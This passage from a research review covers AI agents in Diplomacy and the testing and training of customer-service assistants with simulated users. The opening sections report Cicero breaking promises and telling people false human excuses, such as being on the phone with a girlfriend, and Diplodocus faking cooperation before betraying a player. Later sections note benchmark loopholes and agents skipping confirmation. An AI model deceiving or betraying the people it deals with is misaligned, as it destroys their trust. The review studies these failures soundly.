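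Cicero has some reason to keep its promises, because its planner favors orders that people would be likely to give after the same conversation, but this preference is weak. When Cicero chooses its own orders, it adds λ times the log of their probability under the imitation model to their expected score, with λ = 0.003. Suppose people who had made a certain promise would keep it 60% of the time and make one particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The penalty for that move is then 0.003 × log 60, or about 0.012. If the expected score is a share of the whole game, Cicero will break the promise to gain just over one percentage point.

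Bakhtin and colleagues' methods for promoting honesty also concerned only the players' moves. When a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A check against Cicero's planned orders would not have rejected that statement, because it had nothing to do with them. The language model had learned from people, and it produced the sort of excuse a person might give.

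Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a more systematic problem in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned something its partner would dislike, the language model wrote honest messages about it, but the filter removed them all because they would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero said nothing. In the next round, it would often apologise and say that it hadn't seen the partner's message in time. Players often forgave this as an honest mistake and went on cooperating, at least the first time.

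Zijlstra thinks Cicero made this excuse because people often write something similar after a silence. Training on human data kept Cicero's English easy to understand, but Cicero also learned to say things that would be plausible from a person but are false when a program says them. In both examples, the sentence misled people because they understood it perfectly well.

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. In a statement reported in Philstar's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta didn't dispute the deceptions. It called Cicero purely a research project and said it had no plans to use the work in its products.

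### Language models since Cicero

Cicero needed a specially built planner and tens of thousands of human games with messages, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the whole game from written instructions. After each negotiation, the model writes a private summary that includes what it has agreed to and whether it plans to follow through. Such a summary could help settle a dispute like the one over the North Sea, provided it matches what the model then does.

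Talking doesn't always help these models. When *SPIN-Bench* (2025) let models negotiate, OpenAI's o1 controlled fewer centres than it had without messages, possibly because talking makes it easier for weaker players to unite against a strong one. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as before. Over 98% of the models' messages matched their stated aims, but most models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators.

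Other researchers have worked on tactics and style separately. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, and the model outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared the negotiating tactics of language models with those in recorded games between people. The models' tactics differed from people's, but further training could make the models negotiate more like people. A human style might win people's trust, or it might bring more human excuses, and we can't tell which from a comparison with recorded games. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) addresses the listener's side of the problem by using part of Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

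### Cooperation in a game with one winner

A misunderstanding can raise one player's score in Diplomacy, whereas in a fully cooperative game it lowers both players' scores. We therefore can't tell from Cicero's wins whether its allies benefited from trusting it. To find out, researchers would have to follow particular agreements and record what each side gained, or let two allied powers share a score.

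An agent can also use a convention correctly without being cooperative. Zijlstra recalls a game without messages in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these orders as an offer to work together, as most experienced players would. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

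Staying close to human play gave Diplodocus a signal that people could read, whereas conventions learned purely through self-play might have been unreadable to them. But Diplodocus was still rewarded for its own score, and a signal that people trust can also be used to betray them. Changing the incentives may help more here than adding human data. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, DeepMind researchers gave Diplomacy programs a way to agree on joint moves. Programs that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but lost much of it when the other programs punished them.

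## Customer service: replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

Meta could test Cicero on people who were already playing Diplomacy. Developers of customer service agents usually test each new version with a user simulator instead, assuming the agent will do about as well with real customers. Two studies from 2026 checked this assumption by replacing the simulator with people in τ-bench, a widely used test.

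### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent is a language model that has software tools for looking up and changing records and must follow a written policy. The customer is another language model, originally GPT-4, with a short script that the agent can't see. The script gives the customer's name, request and acceptable alternatives.

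After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent scores 1 if the two are identical and its messages included every fact the customer needed, such as a price, and 0 otherwise.

In one task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to exchange both items at once. With GPT-4o as the agent, the conversation went like this:

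1. The customer asks about "a couple of exchanges" and gives his name and zip code to prove his identity.
2. The agent asks for details, and the customer describes only the keyboard.
3. The shop has no exact match in stock, so the customer accepts a keyboard without a backlight.
4. The agent exchanges the keyboard, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
5. The customer brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, but the tool refuses the exchange because the order no longer counts as delivered.
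6. The agent transfers the customer to human staff and scores 0.

The agent was at fault, because the policy required it to make sure the customer had listed everything. But it might well have exchanged both items together if the customer had described them in one message. So an agent's score can depend on how a customer presents a request as well as what they request.

### Comparing people with 31 simulators

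In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, using the same kind of script. Three people did each task, which made 495 conversations. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 simulators and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

They measured four aspects of the customers' behaviour:

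- **D1, communication style**, includes the length of messages, how much it varies, and how often they contain words like "please" and "sorry".
- **D2, information pattern**, covers how much the customer says in the first two messages, and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar details each message contains.
- **D3, clarification**, covers questions, objections such as "are you sure?", and expressions of doubt or certainty.
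- **D4, error reaction**, covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.

Each aspect combines several rates. If M is a simulator's rate and H the rate for people, the Dice score is

$$\mathrm{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the Dice score for politeness is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Equal rates would score 100. The table lists four of the rates and the Dice scores calculated from them.

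| Share of customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Change of plan or alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The User-Sim Index averages the scores for the four aspects with two others:

$$\mathrm{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D1+D2+D3+D4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+\mathrm{Eval}\big).$$

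ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, across tasks grouped by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. GPT-4o's six numbers are 31.5, 84.4, 74.6, 72.4, 90.4 and 73.7, which average 71.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first with 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

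Newer models weren't reliably more like people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, including UserLM-8B, scored between 46.9 and 67.2. At least three of these are small, so their low scores don't show that fine-tuning on human data is a bad idea.

The Dice score heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviour. In one smaller test, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of turns and a simulator never did, which gives a Dice score of zero. The index also compares averages, so it can miss a simulated customer that pursues the wrong goal. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulators ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing a different goal or approving broken work. A version of these measures, adapted to conversations about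 building things like web apps, detected none of the faults. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also chosen the faults.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode", and their example conversations suggest why it is easier.

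In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a zip code and an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later answered another question with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, labelled each detail, explained that it didn't have the order number, and then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It took three turns, while the participant took eight. Full sentences leave the agent less to interpret, and a customer who volunteers details gives the agent fewer chances to act too soon, as it did with Yusuf Rossi's keyboard.

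Simulated customers also help an agent recover from mistakes by offering alternatives, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to put things right. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, without saying what to do next. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and suggested something the agent could do in the meantime.

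It's less clear that politeness matters. A polite customer may accept a refusal more readily, which makes it easier for the agent to keep to the policy. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) told simulated customers to be less polite, and the agent's success rate on 18 shop tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. With five runs per task, that is a difference of only three conversations out of 90.

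GPT-4o's frequent expressions of doubt could even make the agent's job harder by prompting needless questions, but they were mostly a manner of speaking. In one conversation it wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be cursed with bad luck, although its script was clear about what the customer wanted.

Nobody has changed these habits one at a time to see how much each contributes to the gap. Part of the gap may also come from asking people to play a role. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers also forget order numbers and misunderstand questions, but they don't have to follow a script about what they want. A participant who skips a line of the script can make the agent fail even if the agent does everything the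 participant asks.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-5 screen the conversations and keeping only those in which people played their part well enough. This probably removed some careless participants, but it may also have removed some of the messy behaviour the study was meant to measure.

### When people and the program disagree about success

After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program had scored as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

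A success rate of 63.6% in 495 conversations means the program counted 315 successes and 180 failures. People therefore called about 127 of the program's failures successful and about 104 of its successes failed or partial, so the two verdicts differed in up to 231 conversations, or nearly half. People were no more likely to call a conversation successful if it had passed the program's check.

The program may be right in some of these cases. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer asks for a dimmer lamp and accepts the wrong one without checking the agent's suggestion. A person could leave that conversation satisfied and discover the mistake only when the lamp arrived. But the program accepts only one final state of the database, so it may fail an agent that solved the problem in another reasonable way.

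If a customer wants to change a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change, the agent should refuse, and the program scores the conversation as a success. The survey had a separate "No" answer for cases where the reason was a policy issue that the agent had clearly explained. The program scored 81% of the conversations with this answer as successes. If Zhou and colleagues counted them as unsuccessful, part of the 33% is a disagreement about what to call a correct refusal, not about what happened.

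The program also gives doing nothing the same score as a correct refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that never replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, because the correct outcome in those tasks leaves the database unchanged. That is about 26 of the 165 tasks, or 16%. The paper also found a few tasks that an agent could pass by printing the whole database. People would be right to call such conversations failures.

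These errors make the exact success rates unreliable, but they affect the comparison between people and simulators less because both worked on the same tasks. The errors could still slightly favour simulators. A person who keeps arguing gives the agent more opportunities to break the policy, so the agent may pass an impossible task more easily with a customer who accepts a refusal.

Replacing the program with a language model's ratings creates a different problem. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations higher than the participants did, especially on how human the agent seemed, where its average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale. It gave slightly lower ratings for task completion.

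### Which people?

Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their first language. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of the 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Customers | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated by GPT-4o | 50.0% |
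| US, Standard American English | 50.6% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% |

The simulator's average almost exactly matched the result for speakers of Standard American English, but it was more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, with 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

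We can't tell from this study whether the agent had trouble with the dialect itself. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite. The agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong in 39.0% of tasks with African American Vernacular English speakers, compared with 25.2% with Standard American English speakers.

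Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Some of this difference would appear even if the simulator behaved exactly like a person, because an agent with a 31% chance of success on a task will still fail it five times in a row about one time in six. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because every group worked from the same set of tasks.

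### Can better instructions fix the simulator?

Telling a simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers names and home cities from particular countries. This brought the results closer to those of Indian participants but further from those of Kenyan participants.

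Simulated users also differ from real ones outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Giving the simulator shorter instructions and examples of real messages changed such averages, but a program could still easily tell the simulated conversations from the real ones.

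*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) got better results with a more elaborate method. It used a language model to rewrite a program that generates instructions for simulated customers, and kept the versions whose conversations most resembled the 495 that Zhou and colleagues had collected from people. On the shop and airline tasks, this raised the average of D1 to D4 from 57.1 to 74.5, compared with 93.4 for people. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the method selected for features like these. Better evidence comes from human judges, who took the new simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the original simulator. The rate for the new customers was about the same as for real people.

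### What a simulator score establishes

An agent that does well in τ-bench can usually find the right records and make the right changes for customers who explain themselves as that simulator does. Its success rate isn't a good estimate of how often it would satisfy real customers, and the rate can vary with the simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The choice of simulator also matters when an agent is trained with one, and Suh and colleagues set out to measure that effect.

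The evidence about people is limited, since each study paired them with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators kept roughly the same order, but they collected no new human conversations. Their D4 measure is also weak evidence about how customers react to errors, because it counts certain words wherever they occur. For example, it counts "instead" as a sign of a change of plan, but one participant used the word in an opening request to swap a luggage set for the same one "in red instead", before the agent had done anything wrong.

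Simulators might still show which of two agents is better, even if they overstate how well both perform. Neither study could test this because each used only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared rankings of agents, using six simulators and 351 sessions with real users. The simulator that came closest to the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like the users, so the most realistic simulator isn't necessarily the best for ranking agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

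## Assistants trained with simulated users

Developers also train assistants with simulated users, so an unrealistic simulator can affect how an assistant behaves as well as inflate its test scores. Two research groups have trained assistants this way and tested them with people, and one group varied only the simulated user.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Developers usually reward an assistant for one reply at a time. When a request is vague, this favours a full answer over a clarifying question, because the question doesn't yet give the user anything. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

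Let h be the conversation so far, m the assistant's reply, g the user's goal and f the part of the conversation still to come. The reward for the reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big],$$

where R* is a score for the whole conversation. To estimate this average, the researchers had the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns with a role-played simulator, GPT-4o-mini with instructions to act as a user who had the goal g. They scored each conversation as

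$$R^*=\text{success}-\min(\lambda\times\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{rating}.$$

The definition of success depends on the task; for a maths problem, it could be whether the answer is right. The middle term penalizes text the user has to read and write. For the rating, another language model scores how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant wrote one that also lowercased everything and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained assistant first asked how the user wanted the text split. A judge scoring only the immediate reply rated the program higher, because the question hadn't produced anything yet. After two or three more simulated turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a program that worked.

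Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on writing, coding and maths. Working with simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5% of the maths problems, up from 11.0% before training. The untrained model solved 12.5% when told to ask questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification of 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%, but it also failed to give a direct answer to 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

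The researchers then had 201 online workers write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. Users of the trained assistant also finished 10.4% sooner. Wu and colleagues reported a 17.6% overall increase in satisfaction. With only about 65 people per assistant, the difference in top ratings is barely larger than chance could produce. Some participants complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

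This study tested the whole method against no training, so it can't show how much the choice of simulated user mattered.

### Changing only the training partner

Suh and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of that choice. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with the same rewards and settings but different simulated users. They built all the main simulated users from one 14-billion-parameter model.

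Three of the simulated users were role-played. The basic version received a goal and instructions to act like a person who makes little effort and sometimes makes mistakes, and it generated all of the user's messages. Another started from a real user's opening message and generated the rest. A third also received a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.

Suh and colleagues made the fine-tuned simulator by training a model on about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. Developers normally train a model to predict the assistant's messages in such conversations, but this one learned to predict the user's messages, including when the user leaves. Another model had summarised each user's goal in a sentence, and the simulator learned to write messages that fitted the summary. During the assistant's training, the simulator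 also started from real opening messages.

The assistant and its partner talked for up to five exchanges. Two judge models then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward. The judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out from the conversation. For each starting point, the researchers ran five conversations and made the assistant's messages more likely if their conversation scored above the group's average. Each assistant was trained with this method, called GRPO, on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, with the same small KL penalty.

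The researchers first tested the assistants on 1,024 real conversations they had kept out of training. Each assistant wrote only the next reply, and three new judge models checked it against about 11 requirements.

| Training partner | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-played | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
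| Role-played, real openings and varied manners | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-played one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. There was no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on working out what the user wants.

Next, 283 people did the same kinds of writing task as in Wu and colleagues' study. At each turn, they saw unlabelled replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. They did this for at least five turns. Counting ties as half a win, the results were:

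| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-played simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against basic role-played | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more natural and more attentive to what they had said, though some found it long-winded. The improvement was modest, since people still favoured the untrained assistant about 42% of the time.

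The simulators in the human study also differed in more than fine-tuning, because the basic role-played simulator invented its opening messages and the fine-tuned one used real ones. In the checklist test, real openings alone closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap. Suh and colleagues didn't test the better role-played versions with people, so we don't know how much of the 57.3% depends on fine-tuning. They also trained only one assistant with each partner, although the checklist results came out in the same order when they repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

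Wu and colleagues found a benefit with people and Suh and colleagues didn't, which is surprising because Suh and colleagues' basic role-played simulator used Wu and colleagues' instructions. But Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant, used document writing as the training task, and included length and engagement in the reward. Their participants each rated a single assistant, while Suh and colleagues' participants compared two. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so the 50.6% doesn't show that training with role-played users never helps.

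### Good scores with a familiar partner

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, a form of cross-play. The table gives the training judges' ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Scoring well is easier with some simulators than with others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Partner in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-played simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
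|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-played simulator would conclude that the two trained assistants were equally good, but they were 9.6 points apart with the fine-tuned simulator. One assistant's familiarity with its own training partner can't explain the result in the last row, because neither assistant had trained with that simulator. That simulator had learned from separate conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT.

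Even tests with the fine-tuned simulator overestimated the assistant trained with the basic role-played simulator. That assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one in these tests, but people saw no improvement. Part of this gain may reflect the judges' preferences, since the same judges had supplied the reward during training.

### Why later turns are harder

Suh and colleagues also compared how two assistants performed as conversations got longer. One was trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the other with the role-played simulator that used real openings. When the fine-tuned simulator was the partner, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the gap between them grew because the one trained with role-played users declined faster. When the role-played simulator was the partner, the gap stayed about the same regardless of conversation length.

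An assistant trained with simulated users can fail with human users because a bad reply affects what the user writes next. A confused user may answer with a fragment or ask for something else, which takes the conversation further from those the assistant was trained on. A role-played user tends to restate the request clearly, which gives the assistant a chance to recover. Suppose one assistant has a 5% chance of losing track of the request at each turn, another has a 10% chance, and neither ever recovers. The gap between them is five percentage points after one turn, but 18 points after five turns, when the first has lost track in 23% of its conversations and the second in 41%.

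Some of the decline may come from how Suh and colleagues grouped conversations by length. The fine-tuned simulator can end a conversation once its request is met, so the longer conversations may include more hard requests and more failures. In the human study, where everyone stayed for at least five turns, the better assistant's win rate also tended to rise, but there were too few choices at each turn to be sure.

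### A larger role player is still an assistant

Using more capable models to role-play users did not significantly change the performance of the assistants Suh and colleagues trained. They replaced the 14-billion-parameter model behind their best role-played simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%.

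A larger fine-tuned simulator can learn more detail from the same human messages, and the larger ones did predict users' words better. A larger role-played simulator may write more fluently, but its instructions don't show how often people ignore a question or leave without saying thank you. The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it separately.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that a stronger assistant can even be worse at staying in the user's role. In their test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user who asked the question normally wouldn't know the answer either. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided giving an answer only 38.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94.0% for UserLM-8b, a simulator the researchers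 had trained on WildChat. UserLM-8b could also recognise when real users had ended their conversations, which GPT-4o almost never did.

### Training on real messages without a simulator

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. They cut off real WildChat conversations before one of ChatGPT's replies, had the assistant write that reply, and used the same judges to reward it. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements in the checklist test, almost the same as the 61.5% met by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and it beat every assistant trained with role-played users.

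Most of the benefit may therefore come from practising on messages that people wrote. But the checklist test favours this simpler method because the test and the training have the same format. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher, possibly because it had practised dealing with the consequences of its own replies. The researchers didn't compare the two methods in conversations with human users.

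### Why UserLM made a poor τ-bench customer

Training with fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but UserLM-8b ranked low when Zhou and colleagues had it play customers in τ-bench. It scored 62.0 on their User-Sim Index, compared with 76.0 for the best role-played simulator. Its messages averaged 4.8 details such as order numbers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

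The two results concern different models doing different jobs. UserLM learned from open-ended chats, with only a general summary of what each user wanted, so the simulator chooses the wording and many of the details. A τ-bench customer must keep to a particular name, order and set of acceptable alternatives, and mention them at suitable moments. Zhou and colleagues blame the fine-tuned simulators' poor results on difficulty following such complex roles. Suh and colleagues also warn that their simulator would do poorly in τ-bench.

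Size alone is an unlikely explanation. Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model that Zhou and colleagues simply instructed to play the customer, scored 69.5. The assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator also met slightly more requirements than the one trained with the role-playing 32-billion-parameter simulator. A small fine-tuned model can be a useful partner for ordinary chat even if it can't follow a detailed script.

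The model each simulator was built from may also matter. Naous and colleagues started with a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, because this made UserLM's messages more like people's, while Suh and colleagues started with one that already had. Nobody in these studies tried UserLM as a training partner for Suh and colleagues' assistant, or Suh and colleagues' simulator as a τ-bench customer, so we can't say how much the starting model contributed.

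A simulator does not have to resemble people in every way to be useful for training. Suh and colleagues compared several measures of realism with the quality of the resulting assistants. Simulators that matched people in message length, meaning and when they left the conversation tended to train better assistants. How closely simulators matched people in word length and capitalisation was unrelated to the assistants' quality.

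### Is a harder simulator more realistic?

Naous and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average score as an assistant on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user to 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more, which could expose real weaknesses in the assistant.

But some of the drop may have come from missing information. UserLM's messages included about 76% of the details in the original tasks, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. They also added requirements, such as a ban on two of Python's built-in functions. To make this small model usable, the researchers prevented it from ending the conversation and discarded any message over 25 words, which by design spread the task over more messages. Without results from people doing the same tasks, we can't tell whether 57.4% is closer to how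 the assistant would score with human users.

### Hiding part of what the user said

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied missing information in isolation. They kept the same simulated user but replaced some of its sentences with an "inaudible" marker before passing its messages to the agent. The opening message always arrived complete. In a later message, a user might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number, and request a refund to the original card, in three separate sentences. The agent might see only the first and last sentences, with the marker in place of the order number. The simulated user's own record of the conversation still contained the full message, just as a person would remember what they had said. The agent could ask the user to repeat the number or sometimes find the order another way.

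The researchers trained Qwen agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO. Their main tests used a booking task and the online shop in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, the success rates in the shop were:

| Sentences hidden in training | With clear users | With 40% of sentences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% |
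| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| A mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% | 51.0% | 43.1% |
| Gradually increasing to 40% | 52.9% | 42.2% |

Training with clear users improved the agent's performance with both clear and unclear users. Hiding a fixed share of sentences throughout training made the agent worse with clear users and no better with unclear ones. The mixed and gradual schedules scored one or two points higher when sentences were missing, but that difference is too small to distinguish from noise on a test of 34 tasks. Results for the smaller agent were less consistent, but no schedule that hid sentences reliably helped it either.

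### Asking more often changes little

An agent that misses part of a message could ask the user to repeat it. On the booking task, Bao and colleagues told the agent that replies might be incomplete, and it asked five times as often after a hidden sentence. With 40% of sentences hidden, the warning raised the untrained agent's success rate by 1.9 points and lowered the trained agent's by 1.2, both within noise.

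The timing of the question mattered more. The researchers found 150 places in conversations where a useful detail seemed to be missing, and continued copies of each conversation from that point in different ways. Restoring the hidden sentence raised the agent's average reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask once at that point recovered 41% of this gain, but making it ask every time something was hidden recovered only 12%. A later check found mistakes in how the places had been chosen. In the 105 that passed, asking once recovered 25%, so the exact benefit is uncertain.

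Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered only 14% of the gain. That information alone was therefore not enough for these small models, which also had to choose the right next step.

Training with clear users taught the shop agent to act without confirmation. When a user's "yes" was hidden, the untrained agent usually asked again, but the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, so skipping confirmation did not lower the agent's reward if it guessed correctly.

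Agents trained with unclear users did learn one way to cope, which was to get the user to write more. Even when nothing was hidden, the simulated user wrote 28.7 sentences per conversation with an agent trained with 40% of the user's sentences hidden, compared with 19.1 with an agent trained with clear users. Repeating information makes a lost sentence less harmful, but a real customer might not want to write about 50% more.

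### Giving credit to the right turn

GRPO compares whole conversations, so it gives all the turns in a conversation the same credit. If the agent asks a sensible question and then makes an unrelated mistake, training discourages both. Bao and colleagues therefore added a comparison between turns in similar situations.

Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note saying what the task requires, what is missing and how its recent searches or bookings turned out. The researchers run eight conversations for each task and group turns whose notes describe the same situation. In the booking task, this means the same type of booking, the same kinds of detail known and the same kind of result from the last search or booking. A group must include turns from at least three conversations. A turn's total credit is then

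$$A=A_{\text{conversation}}+\frac{G-\bar G}{\sigma},\qquad G=0.95^{k}R.$$

R is the conversation's reward and k is the number of turns left, so G is higher when success comes sooner. Ḡ is the average of G in the group, and σ is the spread of rewards across the task's conversations. The added term is limited to between −3 and 3.

Suppose that in three of eight conversations, the agent reaches a point where it has found restaurants but doesn't know the day. Four of the eight succeed, so σ is 0.5 and the credit for a whole conversation is +1 or −1.

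| What the agent does | Turns left | Result | G | Credit for the conversation | Added credit for the turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | 3 | Success | 0.86 | +1 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | 5 | Success | 0.77 | +1 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without it | 11 | Failure | 0 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

Training now favours asking at this point, without rewarding questions in general. The notes can be wrong, as long as the agent makes the same mistakes in similar situations. The researchers had earlier tried rewarding accurate notes, but performance didn't improve.

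On the booking task, with 40% of sentences hidden in the test, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rates were:

| Training partner | GRPO | With state-based credit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear users | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| 40% of sentences hidden | 74.8% | 81.5% |

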